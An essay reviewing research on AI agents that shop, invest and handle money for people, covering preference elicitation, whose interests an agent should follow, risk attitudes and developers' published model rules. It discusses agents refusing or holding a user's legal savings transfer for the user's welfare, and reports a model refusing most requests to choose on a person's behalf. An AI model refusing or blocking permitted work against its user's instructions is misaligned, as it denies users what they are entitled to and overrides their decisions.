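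Ellis and Huang looked for up to four such reversals in each person's first 13 choices, including reversals in the opposite direction. A quarter of participants showed none, and 23% showed three or four. Each extra reversal lowered the match rate by 4.1 percentage points for the agent given the prompt and by 2.6 points for the agent given the choices. Among people with no reversals, the two agents did about equally well. One possible reason is that people who break the theory would need to explain how they treat probabilities as well as how they value money, whereas their choices already reflect both. Some reversals may also be careless answers, which would make anyone harder to predict.

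Choices had an advantage on average, but results varied a lot between participants. The agent with the choices did better for 46% of them, the agent with the prompt did better for 28%, and the two tied for the rest. When participants had to pick one of the agents to decide for them, only 56% of those for whom one agent did better picked that agent, which is not reliably better than chance. Most picked the agent they expected to do at least as well as the other, so the problem was that their expectations were often wrong.

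A product that lets users choose between "follow my instructions" and "learn from my history" would therefore leave many of them with the worse option. Giving the agent both kinds of information doesn't fully solve this, because it still has to decide what to do when they conflict. When they did, Claude followed the prompt 67% of the time and GPT-5.4 49% of the time, and few users would know this about the agent they had chosen.

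### Misjudged reasons and misread instructions

People struggled to describe what they wanted even from lotteries, which differ only in their prizes and probabilities. They can also be wrong about what drives their choices. *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (2026) compared people's stated reasons for wanting an AI's help with writing tasks to the choices they made. They ranked urgency as most important, but it had almost no effect on their choices. The strongest influence was how much effort the task would take, which they ranked slightly lower. An agent that relied on their rankings would have offered help with the wrong tasks. People also differ in how well they state what they want, and Ellis and Huang cite a bargaining study by Imas, Lee and Misra in which those differences affected the deals that AI agents reached.

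An AI can misread even a good description of what a person wants. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, had six models turn written descriptions of people's preferences into dollar values for flights, flats and hotel rooms. They asked for these values in two ways. In the first, they asked for the most the person would pay for each option. In the second, they showed two priced options and asked how much the second price would have to change for the person to like both equally.

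The two methods should give the same result. Suppose a model estimates that a traveller would pay up to $500 for flight A, which costs $400, and up to $420 for flight B, which costs $350. Flight A would leave the traveller $100 better off and flight B $70, so B's price would have to fall by $30 for the flights to be equally good. If the same model compares the flights directly and estimates that B's price could rise by $20 before they were equally good, its recommendation has switched from A to B.

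Ford and colleagues found clear reversals like this in 2.1% of comparisons for GPT-5.5 and 12.5% for Claude Opus 4.8. The other models fell between the two or matched GPT-5.5. Smaller disagreements were much more common. The study had no human answers to compare with, so it can't show which method was closer to what a person would want. People also give inconsistent answers when the wording changes, but an agent's designer chooses how the agent values options internally, and the user never sees that choice.

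### When the AI asks

When an instruction is vague, an AI can ask the person what they want, but current models are not very good at this. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier evaluation in which 29% of leading models' attempts to find out a user's preferences led to an answer that suited the user less well than a generic one.

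Their own system, CAPE, uses the fact that preferences tend to go together. Someone who wants a detailed explanation often wants worked examples too. CAPE learns these patterns from the complete preferences of many other people. With a new user, it starts from what is typical, updates its estimates after each answer, and next asks the question that should reduce its uncertainty most. The lottery example used the same method to choose the question about a 50% chance of $150. After five questions, responses based on CAPE's estimates scored 80.8% for fit with the user's preferences, compared with 68.5% for a system that had learned to ask questions by trial and error. The users were simulated, and their preferences were about how an AI should explain things, not what it should buy. CAPE would presumably help less with a person who has an unusual combination of tastes, since it fills gaps with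 what similar people want.

All of this assumes the user has a preference to report. Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026), in *Beyond expert users*, argue that shoppers often don't. A first-time buyer of hiking boots can name a budget but may never have heard of lug depth, which affects the terrain the boots can handle. An AI can learn a shopper's budget by asking, but the shopper may need to see examples before choosing a neckline, or hear an explanation before choosing between two unfamiliar fabrics.

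Saracay and colleagues tested this with 25 people who imagined buying a sweater. Nobody could state a preference on all ten features when simply asked. Participants then stated a preference 85% of the time after asking for examples and 75% of the time after an explanation. Any written answer counted as a preference, so some of these new preferences may have been weak.

They then tested five AI models with simulated shoppers built from real people's purchases and ratings. The shoppers could form a preference only after the right kind of help. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended the right item 94.3% of the time when it had the shopper's full preferences from the start. When it had to learn them in a conversation of up to five turns, the shopper ended up with the right item only 27.6% of the time. No model did better than 56% for clothes, films or books. The models asked many questions and showed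 examples, but they didn't volunteer explanations of technical features. A fifth of GPT-5.2's questions were requests to confirm something the shopper had already said.

The two models given the shopper's history still did poorly. GPT-4.1 mini's success rate in clothing was 42% without the history and 34% with it. Both models are older, and real shoppers can look up an unfamiliar term themselves. Still, a long purchase record is less useful than a few well-chosen lottery choices if the agent can't work out which parts of the record are relevant to the new purchase.

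### Do longer interviews help?

If a few questions aren't enough, an AI can interview the person. *AI-Moderated Interviews for Market Research and Digital Twins Calibration* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of asking homeowners about windows and doors. An AI interviewed 139 of them and asked follow-up questions, 154 answered a fixed list of questions, and professional interviewers spoke to 24. On the same budget of about $5,000, the AI interviews uncovered 238 different customer needs, compared with 188 for the fixed list and 109 for the professionals. In samples of 24 interviews, the AI uncovered about as many needs as the professionals (111.5 and 109), while the fixed list uncovered 75.9.

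The researchers also used the transcripts to predict how each person would rate some advertisements. On a scale where 1 is perfect, predictions scored 0.743 with the AI interviews and 0.742 with the fixed list. Predictions from age, income and similar facts alone scored about 0.73. The interviews brought up many more needs but barely improved the predictions. Adding the person's reaction to one similar advertisement did improve them.

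A much longer interview gave a similar result for economic choices. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), an AI interviewed 1,052 American adults for about two hours each about their lives and views. Given a person's transcript, a model correctly predicted 69.4% of their answers to a social survey, compared with 60.4% when given only demographic facts. When participants retook the survey two weeks later, they gave the same answer 79.5% of the time.

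But the researchers also had participants play games for real money, such as deciding how much to share with a stranger. The model's average error was 0.29 when it used both interviews and survey answers, slightly worse than the 0.27 with demographic facts alone. When participants played again, their own choices differed by 0.21. A person's life story seems to help more in predicting their opinions than in predicting what they do with money. Before an agent makes a purchase, having the person make two or three practice decisions of the same kind may be more useful than hours of conversation.

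### Why errors grow with the number of attributes

*Artificial Intelligence Clones* (Liang, 2025) explains mathematically why an AI's job gets harder as more attributes matter. The model is mainly about AI versions of people searching for partners, but Liang also applies it to a family looking for a home.

In this model, the family's ideal home is a point in a space with one dimension for each attribute, such as light, noise or distance from school. Real homes are scattered evenly within a distance of one from that point, and homes closer to it are better. The family learns a home's exact position by visiting it. The AI can compare any number of homes, but its estimates of the family's ideal and of each home are slightly wrong, with a random error in every attribute.

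With one attribute, the best of m homes a family visits is on average 1/(m + 1) away from the ideal. The average distance for the AI's best find never shrinks to zero, however many homes it searches, because a home may seem to match exactly only because of the errors. If the typical error is 0.05, visiting 17 homes gives a better result on average than having the AI search infinitely many. Few families would visit that many, so the AI is still useful.

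With enough attributes, a family does better by visiting just two homes than by relying on the AI. In Liang's simulation, this happens at about 150 attributes when the AI searches 10,000 homes with a larger error (a variance of 0.05 per attribute). The errors in the AI's estimates of the family and of the home have a combined variance of 0.1 per attribute, so the expected squared error across 150 attributes is 15, while the true squared distance between family and home is never more than 1. The AI's choice then depends mostly on which home's errors happen to make it look closest to what the family wants.

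Although visiting homes does better in this model, neither method finds a good home when there are 150 attributes. A home picked at random is on average 0.993 from the ideal, and the better of two is 0.990 away. The model also keeps every home within a distance of one of the ideal, however many attributes there are, but doesn't scale down the error that each new attribute adds. If real differences between homes grew along with the errors, a large search would keep more of its advantage.

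Liang also notes that the result may not apply if only a few attributes matter or if some can be predicted from others. The simulated users in Bose and colleagues' tests each cared about only two to four of the 20 to 30 possible criteria. If house buyers also care about only a few attributes, the agent mainly has to find out which ones matter to this buyer, and can then search thousands of listings with much less risk. If they weigh 150 attributes at once, even an AI shortlist for the family to visit would help little, because Liang expects it to be little better than a random selection.

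### Changing preferences and one-off purchases

Even a correct record of what someone wants goes out of date. A traveller who put up with long layovers as a student may hate them at 40. An agent cannot easily tell such a change from an ordinary slip. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) had more than 400 people decide which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, and repeated some of the cases over three to five sessions. On average, people changed their answer to the same case 6% to 20% of the time, and did so more often when the case involved more trade-offs. Some seemed to have simplified how they decided, while others varied without any clear pattern. For the least consistent people, models trained on earlier answers also became less accurate over time.

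These were moral decisions about strangers, so the percentages may not carry over to shopping. But an agent has the same problem when a user who has always bought the cheapest coffee suddenly buys an expensive one. The change could be a new taste, a gift or a mistake. If the agent adapts at once, it may keep sending the wrong coffee, and if it waits for more evidence, it may ignore a real change for months. The user can answer "Would you like this one from now on?" in a few seconds. For a purchase that repeats every month, a wrong guess also wastes little money and is easy to correct.

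There is no such second chance with a house. Most people have bought few homes or none, and a previous purchase may date from before they had children or worked from home. The agent can still build a small record of the buyer's preferences before it commits any money. It can show the buyer pairs of real listings, ask which they prefer, and repeat a pair later to see whether the answer holds. It can also explain things they may not have considered, such as how a short lease affects resale value. The buyer will probably change their mind after the first few viewings, when they notice problems such as a dark kitchen or traffic noise. If the agent treats the original brief as final, it will keep searching for a home the buyer no longer wants.

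## Which account of a person's interests should the AI follow?

Even a perfect record of what someone has said and done may not show what an agent should do when parts of that record conflict. Suppose a user tells an agent in January to build up savings, and by June the account holds $4,000. At midnight one night, after watching football, the user asks the agent to move all of it into a betting account. Betting is legal where the user lives, the money is theirs, and the agent has the access it needs.

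The right response depends on the agent's value specification, the rule that defines a good decision for its principal. The three standards introduced earlier were instruction, preference and interest. This section divides preference in two, because what a person's behaviour implies they want can differ from what they would want if they were informed and calm. It also adds a fifth candidate, the norms of a role such as broker or trustee.

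| What the agent follows | What it does at midnight |
|---|---|
| The latest instruction | Moves the $4,000 |
| Past behaviour | Moves it if the user usually bets at this hour |
| Informed, calm preference | Explains the odds, and holds the money if it expects the user to regret the transfer |
| Welfare | Refuses if the user can't afford to lose the money |
| The norms of a role | Moves it if the agent is a kind of broker, refuses if it is a kind of trustee |

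### The latest instruction

An agent that obeys the user's latest instruction is predictable and easy to check. The user may also have a good reason for it that the agent doesn't know about.

But January's request was an instruction too. People often set up a savings plan because they expect to be tempted later, and an agent that always obeys the latest request defeats the purpose of the plan. Following the newer request is therefore not neutral, even though people do change their minds and don't want an agent that holds them to old plans.

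People could instead make rules that limit their own later instructions. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes always-on agents whose users define in advance what the agents may do on their own. A cautious saver might tell such an agent to "never touch the savings after 10 p.m." The rule would help only if the saver couldn't delete it at midnight, so deleting it would also need a delay. The user in the example wrote no such rule, and "build up savings" doesn't clearly forbid a withdrawal.

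### What past behaviour shows

Suppose the user has moved money into savings on 20 mornings and into the betting account on 15 late nights. An agent that learns from behaviour could conclude that this person likes to save in the morning and bet at night. If it had standing authority to move money, it might make the betting deposit before the user asked. It would then count each deposit as more evidence that the user wants to bet, even if the user hated every deposit.

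Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a way to judge what is better for people whose choices conflict. In *Beyond Revealed Preference* (2009), they count one option as better than another only if the person never picks the second when the first is available, whatever the circumstances. This user picks saving in the morning and betting at night, so the rule ranks neither above the other. The rule can still settle smaller questions, such as whether to pay $5 for an instant transfer when a free one is just as fast. If the user never does, the agent shouldn't either.

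Bernheim and Rangel also let an observer discard choices that rest on a misunderstanding. In their example, American visitors to Britain look left and step in front of a car coming from the right. Stepping out doesn't show that they wanted to be hit. If the midnight user believes that six losses in a row make a win more likely, the agent could discard the night-time choices for the same reason and follow the morning ones. But a user who knows the odds and is merely excited hasn't misunderstood anything, so the conflict between the night-time and morning choices remains.

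### What the person would want if informed and calm

Some evidence suggests that people dislike their own habits when they see them laid out. Cheng, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Oracles*, analysed about 140,000 prompts that 52 people had sent to chatbots. Many hadn't realised how often they treated an AI as an authority on personal questions, such as whether to quit a job, and they were dissatisfied when they found out. An agent that took their behaviour as a sign of what they wanted would have encouraged more of it. But it is easy to say you are dissatisfied, and some of them may have carried on as before.

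In *Preference Purification and the Inner Rational Agent* (2016), Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden object to the idea of recovering people's "true" preferences. They argue that this idea treats a person as a rational being with consistent preferences, trapped inside a psychological shell that distorts its choices, and that psychology gives no reason to believe in this inner being. For example, someone in a cafeteria might choose cake when it is at the front of the counter and fruit when the fruit is there instead. Even with unlimited attention, information and self-control, this person might still find cake more attractive when they see it first. This isn't a mistake in reasoning, so correcting mistakes wouldn't reveal which food they truly prefer.

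Someone who enjoys betting at night and regrets it in the morning may also have no further preference for the agent to discover once it has corrected any false beliefs about the odds. A designer who then treats the morning regret as the person's real preference is making a value judgement. Judgement can be distorted in the morning too, since someone looking at a loss may forget how much they enjoyed the evening.

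Bernheim replied in *In Defense of Behavioral Welfare Economics* (2021) that his method doesn't need an inner rational agent. An analyst using it sets a choice aside only when there is evidence that the person misunderstood the options, and otherwise accepts that the person's choices conflict. This answers the objection, but it makes the method less useful to an AI agent, which has to do something with the $4,000 even when the person's choices conflict.

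Sugden would give up the search for true preferences. In *The Community of Advantage* (2018), he judges economic arrangements by the opportunities they give people, and treats people as responsible for their choices whenever they make them. An agent built on this view would make the transfer. The view is harder to apply to gamblers who ask casinos to ban them, because they are asking for fewer opportunities.

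### Welfare and paternalism

If the $4,000 is all the user has to fall back on if they lose their job or their boiler breaks, an agent that serves the user's welfare refuses to move it. To judge this correctly, the agent has to know about the user's rent, debts and other accounts, and how much they enjoy betting. For someone with $200,000 elsewhere, the same bet might be an expensive but harmless night out. It is also hard to say where such an agent should stop, because if it can refuse a bet for the user's own good, it could also refuse to buy cigarettes, a motorcycle or an extravagant wedding.

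Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024) wrote the three papers in *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, with funding from OpenAI. They cite an influential account that defines paternalism as interfering with someone's autonomy, without their consent, in the belief that this will benefit them. They point out that a financial adviser can't stop a client from putting all their savings into cryptocurrency, but doesn't have to help.

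Under this distinction, an agent's refusal to make a transfer at midnight is fairly mild if the user can open a banking app and do it in two minutes. The refusal matters much more if the agent runs all the accounts and the user no longer knows how to make the transfer. The same refusal therefore becomes more paternalistic as people delegate more.

John Stuart Mill opposed paternalism in *On Liberty* (1859), but he allowed one person to seize another about to step onto an unsafe bridge if there was no time for a warning, because the person crossing doesn't want to fall into the river. If there was time and the danger wasn't certain, Mill would only warn them. An AI agent nearly always has time to warn the user, so Mill's exception rarely justifies blocking a transfer outright.

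The risk that a user will regret a request might justify a short wait. *Regulation for Conservatives* (Camerer et al., 2003) defends measures that greatly help people who are making a mistake and do little harm to everyone else. Suppose that holding the $4,000 transfer until 9 a.m. causes $20 worth of annoyance to a user who wouldn't have regretted it and saves $2,000 for one who would. The wait is worthwhile on average if more than about 1% of such requests are mistakes. If the wait were just as annoying for a $20 bet but saved the regretful user only $10, about two-thirds of requests would have to be mistakes. With these invented figures, an agent should pause before emptying the savings account but place the small bet immediately. A pause is less helpful to someone with a gambling addiction, who may still want to bet at 9 a.m.

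### The norms of a role

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that preferences are the wrong target for AI. People don't have a complete ranking of options. They often form a preference on the spot, from values such as being a good parent or a loyal friend, and a ranking leaves out what those values mean to them. Some values also can't be measured on a single scale, and the paper argues that an agent can be rational without trying to do so. It therefore proposes that an AI meet standards that suit its social role and that the people it affects agree on.

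A role can settle questions that the user's preferences leave open. A broker who receives an order to sell shares sells them, perhaps after warning the client. A trustee who holds money for a stated purpose doesn't release it for a bet. The midnight request is difficult partly because the user seemed to make the AI a trustee in January and is now treating it as a broker.

A general assistant's role is unclear, though, because the same product may book flights, buy groceries and manage a pension, and no profession has combined these jobs. Existing norms may also suit the profession more than its clients. If new norms are set by everyone they affect, the betting company could have a say in them too.

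A defender of preference satisfaction can accept much of this criticism. Preferences can cover how an agent behaves as well as what it buys, so a user who wants a strict trustee can ask for one. On this view, roles are worth having because people want what they provide. People also disagree about what makes a good life, and an agent that follows each user's preferences doesn't have to decide whether the saver or the gambler lives better. If a user understands a norm, has thought about it and still rejects it, it is hard to see what entitles the agent to impose it for the user's benefit.

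This is a good argument for letting people set their own goals, but it doesn't resolve cases where a person's goals at one hour conflict with their goals at another. A role can provide a procedure for those cases. For the midnight request, the agent could reasonably state the likely loss, offer to move a small amount at once, hold the rest until morning and then do what the user says. If the agent had asked in January whether it should ever make the user wait, and the user had said yes, the delay would involve little paternalism.

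### Should the agent copy the user's attitude to risk?

Most people are somewhat risk averse. Clatterbuck and colleagues cite experiments by Charles Holt and Susan Laury in which 56% to 81% of participants avoided risk, 13% to 29% were neutral and 6% to 15% sought it out, depending on the experiment. An agent that ignored these differences would often make choices that its user would reject.

Clatterbuck and colleagues describe three positions, taken from the philosopher Johanna Thoma, on how an agent should take risks for another person. Under the deferential view, the agent should adopt the person's attitude to risk as closely as it can. Under the "required" view, some outside standard determines the right attitude, whatever the person's own. Under the permissive view, the agent may adopt any reasonable attitude, including its own or its developer's.

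The choice depends partly on why people care about risk. An adviser might secretly stake a cautious client's retirement savings on a bet that could lose everything, then win and leave the client slightly richer than a safe investment would have. A client who values caution only as a means of getting money has lost nothing, but one who also cares about not having their savings gambled has lost something even though the bet won. People who feel this way have a strong reason to want an agent that copies them.

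Copying can go badly wrong, however. Suppose the midnight user is slightly fond of risk, with utility x^1.1 (g = −0.1 in the earlier formula). A bookmaker offers double or nothing with a 47.5% chance of winning. Betting everything multiplies expected utility by 0.475 × 2^1.1, or about 1.02, so a faithful copy stakes the whole $4,000. If it wins, it stakes the $8,000 for the same reason, and so on. After ten rounds, the user has about one chance in 1,700 of holding $4.1 million, and otherwise has nothing. A small error in estimating g could produce the same result for a user who doesn't like risk.

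It is also unclear which of a person's attitudes the agent should copy. Someone may want safe investments this year and a safe income in retirement, but holding only safe investments for decades makes a low retirement income more likely. Clatterbuck and colleagues reproduce figures from the broker Charles Schwab for three model portfolios from 1970 to 2014.

| | Conservative | Moderate | Aggressive |
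|---|---|---|---|
| Share in stocks | 30% | 60% | 80% |
| Value of $10,000 at the end | $389,519 | $676,126 | $892,028 |
| Largest loss | 14.0% | 32.3% | 44.4% |

An investor who chose the conservative portfolio to feel safe would have ended up with about half a million dollars less than one who chose the aggressive portfolio. These results are hypothetical and come from a period that was good for American stocks. They also assume that the aggressive investor didn't sell after a large loss, as a nervous person might well have done.

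#### A cautious default

The agent needs a default assumption about the user's attitude to risk before it knows the user. The philosopher Lara Buchak argues that anyone deciding for a person whose attitude to risk they don't know should assume the most cautious attitude that is still reasonable. Her example is a carpool driver who finds that the rear seat belts are broken. The driver needs the passengers' permission to drive them without belts, but not to make them late by getting the belts repaired, even if all the passengers later say they would rather have taken the risk.

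Clatterbuck and colleagues reply that this counts the harm of exposing people to losses but not the harm of depriving them of gains. A client has grounds to complain if an over-cautious planner takes away their chance of a larger pension. Treating a loss as much worse than a missed gain of the same size is already risk averse, so the principle assumes part of what it is meant to support.

The seat belt example is persuasive because the possible harm is severe and the delay is minor. How cautious an agent is with money by default could depend on the same two factors, the severity of the possible harm and the burden of caution. Strict caution makes sense when a loss would leave the user unable to pay the rent, but it could be a more expensive mistake than taking risks when the agent is choosing a pension fund for a 25-year-old.

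How often the decision comes up also matters. Many people would refuse a coin toss that pays $1,000 for heads and costs $750 for tails, but would accept 100 of them. The average gain is $125 a toss (half of $1,000 minus half of $750), not the $250 that Clatterbuck and colleagues give. Over 100 tosses, the average gain is $12,500 and the chance of losing money is only about 7%. An agent that makes many small, unrelated decisions should therefore consider their combined risk. Suppose a household buys 30 appliances, and a $60 warranty on each covers a 10% chance of a $400 repair. All 30 warranties would cost $1,800, while the repairs would cost $1,200 on average. A cautious person might buy any one of these warranties, but an agent handling all 30 should usually decline them if the household can afford a few repairs.

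#### Limits on how far the agent follows the user

Developers can also let an agent copy its user within limits. Clatterbuck and colleagues compare this with driving, where people reasonably differ in how cautiously they drive but nobody should build a self-driving car that imitates a reckless driver. They ask whether it would be responsible to offer a financial assistant that puts everything into lottery tickets or fashionable cryptocurrencies. They recommend limits but set no general threshold, because the right one depends on the stakes and the type of decision.

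A limit of g = 0 would be enough to prevent the double-or-nothing bet. The bet returns an average of 95 cents on the dollar, so an agent that isn't allowed to seek risk would decline it. But the limit would also stop a user from buying a $2 lottery ticket for fun. A cap on how much the agent can lose without new approval would allow the ticket and still protect the savings.

Developers could instead offer a menu of agents with fixed attitudes, as pension plans offer a few funds, rather than copying each user's attitudes. They could then publish a track record for each agent. For a cautious travel agent and a bold one, this might show what share of flights users missed and how long they waited at airports. A track record is harder to produce for an agent tuned to one person, because it has no large group of users to report on. But a menu is a poor fit for an agent that writes emails and arranges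 meetings in its user's name, because other people will take its behaviour as the user's own.

For most decisions about money, copying within limits seems the best of these options. It respects people who care how the agent treats risk, and it contains the damage when the agent misjudges them. The agent should start moderately cautious with large sums and adjust as it learns. Clatterbuck and colleagues suggest that after a bad result, the agent could tell the user how likely that result was (one in five, say) and ask whether it should keep taking such risks. The answer shows more about the user's attitude to risk than a rating of the result would, because a user might give a low rating to a sensible gamble that happened to lose.

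### What an agent may not do to other people

So far, only the user has been at risk. If the $4,000 belongs jointly to the user and a partner, the user's preferences alone can't settle what the AI should do, even if the user is informed and calm.

The standard way for economists to include other people is to subtract the costs that a decision imposes on them. Naudé writes this as choosing the option with the highest expected value of U − C, where U is the principal's utility and C is the cost to others. The formula suits problems such as noise or pollution, but it works badly when one person bargains with another.

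Suppose an agent is buying a used sofa. Its principal would pay up to $400, and the seller would accept $250. The agent could bring the price down from $350 to $300 by falsely telling the seller that it has another offer. If the agent counts the seller's losses in full, the lie gains nothing, because the $50 its principal saves is $50 the seller loses. But honest bargaining gains nothing either, for the same reason, so the agent would have no reason to prefer a price of $250 to one of $400. If it counts the seller's losses at half, it has a reason to bargain again, but also a reason to lie, because the lie is now worth $50 − $25 = $25.

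A rule against deception avoids this problem. The agent can push for a low price and keep its principal's limit secret, but it can't invent a rival offer. Human buyers' agents already work under roughly this norm. This is one reason to think Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' argument is strongest where other people are involved. The principal's preferences can't justify lying to the seller, because the seller never agreed to be bound by them.

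Similar limits apply to risk, because people may accept risks to their own money that they have no right to impose on others. Clatterbuck and colleagues imagine a self-driving car whose passenger is very anxious about being late. The car calculates that driving 30 miles an hour over the speed limit gives the best chance of arriving on time. Speeding would faithfully reflect the passenger's caution about lateness, but it would endanger everyone else on the road.

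### What developers' published rules say

The Model Spec is OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists the five main values of the October 2026 version as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Faithfulness to intent is the foundation. Users direct the model's work within limits set by OpenAI and by the developers who build products on its models.

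The document covers a case close to the midnight one. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes its passage about a user who might regret sending an angry email. The model can raise overlooked consequences and help the user reflect, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of what they might eventually decide as a decision they have already made. Mowshowitz summarizes this as warning people that they are being idiots and then letting them be idiots. The model should also use what it knows from earlier conversations, but without overriding the details of the current request. Under these rules, an agent would probably mention the January savings plan, ask whether the user was sure, and make the transfer if they said yes. The passage doesn't clearly allow it to hold the money until morning against the user's wishes.

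OpenAI defends this approach by appealing to human autonomy. It argues that if its models decided which instructions to obey based on the company's view of what is good for society, OpenAI would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". The same argument applies at least as well to a company's view of what is good for each user.

Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models in January 2026 and uses it to train them. Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's rules of action. The constitution also addresses the user's wellbeing more explicitly than OpenAI's rules do. Anthropic wants Claude to consider people's immediate requests, deeper goals and long-term flourishing, while respecting their right to make decisions about their own lives. When someone asks for help with a legal activity that endangers only themselves, Claude should weigh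 their welfare against their autonomy and generally lean towards autonomy. Claude might therefore push back harder than an OpenAI model on the midnight transfer, but it would probably still make the transfer if the user insisted.

The two companies also have similar rules on how to treat other people. Anthropic wants Claude to be honest and considerate towards the other side in a negotiation without representing its interests, which rules out the invented offer for the sofa. OpenAI's value of care includes considering the circumstances of the people affected and following social and professional norms. But OpenAI now lets users explicitly override its principle on controlling side effects. Mowshowitz regrets the change, though it may make little difference in practice.

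Both documents describe how the companies want their models to behave. OpenAI says its models don't yet fully reflect the Model Spec, and Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* warns that Claude's behaviour may fall short of its ideals. Mowshowitz also complains that many of OpenAI's new examples have obvious answers, and so teach a model little about difficult cases. The midnight request is a difficult case, and a model trained on easy ones may handle it differently from one day to the next.

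## What do AI agents choose when instructions leave room?

Someone who asks an agent for "a good desk lamp" hasn't said how much a better rating is worth to them, or whether they would pay extra for a familiar brand. The agent still has to choose, so it relies on tendencies its language model acquired in training, first from a vast amount of human writing and then from developers rewarding some kinds of answer over others. The developers may not have intended these tendencies or even know about them, so researchers have to measure them much as they would measure a person's.

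### Attitudes to risk

It is now mostly settled that language models can make coherent economic choices when the choices are simple. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) gave 12 models, mostly from 2024 and 2025, pairs of investment portfolios described by their average return and standard deviation (roughly, how far returns stray from the average). All 12 favoured a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk whenever a pair included one, and they seldom preferred A to B, B to C and then C to A. But a consistent model can still take more or less risk than the person it is choosing for wants.

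Buchanan and Foster summed up each model's attitude to risk in one number, β, by assuming that it scores a portfolio as

score = average return − β × (standard deviation² + average return²).

Every model was risk averse (β above zero), but the most risk averse had a β nearly four times that of the least. Suppose a safe portfolio returns 6% on average with a standard deviation of 10%, and a risky one returns 10% with a standard deviation of 30%. Their scores are 6 − 136β and 10 − 1,000β, so the risky one scores higher if β is below 4 ÷ 864, or about 0.0046. GPT-4o mini, with a β of about 0.004, would choose the risky portfolio, and GPT-4o, at about 0.007, would choose the safe one. A customer who switched between these two OpenAI models would therefore get a different investment from the same instruction.

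When the two portfolios were identical, several models, including Claude 4.6 Sonnet, also put nearly all the probability on one of the two labels. This is harmless when the options are identical, but the same bias could decide a close choice. Buchanan and Foster had the models answer with a single letter and no reasoning, so the results may not reflect what the models would choose after reasoning.

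Newer models, which can reason before they answer, have mostly moved towards risk neutrality, which means choosing by average payoff alone. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) offered models a choice between a 50% chance of 20 points in a game, worth 10 points on average, and a sure amount between 5 and 15 points. The sure amount at which a model stops gambling is its certainty equivalent, and a lower one means more caution. GPT-4.1 stopped gambling at 7.57 points, GPT-5.1 at 9.29 and GPT-5.6 at 9.49. The last figure is about as close to neutral as a test in whole points can show.

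Rewording the question or reversing the options made almost no difference to GPT-5.6 Sol, Grok 4.6 or Gemini 3.8 Flash. Claude Opus 5 was much less steady, and reversing the options moved its certainty equivalent by almost a full point. (The paper's text calls Opus 5 the most stable of the four, but its figures show the opposite.)

*Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026) argues that models have stable "personalities" in risk-taking. Mikaelson and colleagues think, more simply, that newer models calculate each option's average payoff and choose the higher one, which gives the same answer however the question is phrased. The models' written reasoning fits this explanation, although it is imperfect evidence of how they reached their choices. Most older models could also calculate the averages, but they more often went against them because of the circumstances. Among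 GPT's answers that followed the averages, the share that ignored the circumstances altogether rose from 35% with GPT-4o to 93% with GPT-5.6.

This can be a problem when the right choice depends on a person's circumstances. The traveller with $1,300 in the bank had good reason to buy the safe ticket, even though the risky one left $10 more on average. An agent that only compares averages would buy the risky one.

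#### Larger sums and other people's money

Even the newer models avoid risk when the sums are large. Mikaelson and colleagues raised the average payoff of a gamble from $10 to $10 million. GPT-5.6 Sol was risk-neutral at $10 but gave up about 8% of the average payoff for certainty at $10 million, and Claude Sonnet 5 went from giving up about 10% to 24%. Sonnet 5 would accept a sure $7.6 million or so instead of an even chance of $5 million or $15 million. Someone who tries out an agent with $1,000 may learn little about how it would handle their retirement savings.

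Some models also become more cautious when they choose for a person. The table shows certainty equivalents for a gamble worth 10 points on average.

| Model | Choosing for itself | Choosing for a person |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 9.60 | 7.76 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 9.10 | 7.98 |
| GLM-5.2 | 9.50 | 8.34 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 9.50 | 9.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 9.50 | 9.48 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9.50 | 9.50 |

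Most people are somewhat risk averse, so the models at the top probably better match the preferences of a user they know nothing about. GPT-5.6 Sol makes no adjustment, so a cautious user has to tell it they are cautious.

Claude Opus 5.5, the successor to Opus 5, refused 69% of the requests to choose points for a person, whereas Opus 5 refused none. The refusals seem to depend on wording. In a task about how much independence an AI should have, Opus 5.5 refused 89% of the time when the gamble came first and 1% of the time when the sure option came first.

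All these gambles had even odds, and a model may manage a real account differently from how it answers questions about lotteries. The results are better evidence that defaults differ between models than of how any one model would manage a pension.

#### Can a developer or user change the default?

A developer can change a model's attitude quite precisely, at least for simple choices. Buchanan and Foster further trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that anyone can download, towards two chosen attitudes. When they tested it on portfolios it had not seen in training, its β was 0.000087 for a target of 0.0001, which is almost neutral, and 0.00456 for a target of 0.0045. The training also nearly removed the preference for one label over the other.

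Users can guide an agent only by writing instructions, and how much these help depends on the situation. In some of Mikaelson and colleagues' realistic scenarios, rewording the prompt moved the model's switching point by 15% to 24% of the distance between the best and worst outcomes. In one about farming policy, most of the movement came from adding an instruction to maximise a particular quantity. Rewording had little effect in scenarios where the prompt already included a definite consequence of a bad result, such as a bridge closing. If this carries over to household finances, "I can't pay the rent if the account falls below $900" should guide an agent more reliably than "be careful".

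### Patience

Agents also have to choose how much to discount future savings. Suppose one washing machine costs $150 more than another but saves $30 of electricity a year for eight years. The savings total $240, but most people value money later less than money now. The more expensive machine is the better buy at a discount rate of 5% a year, which makes the savings worth about $194 today, but not at 15%, which makes them worth only about $135. A user who asks for "the best-value washing machine" has left the agent to pick the rate.

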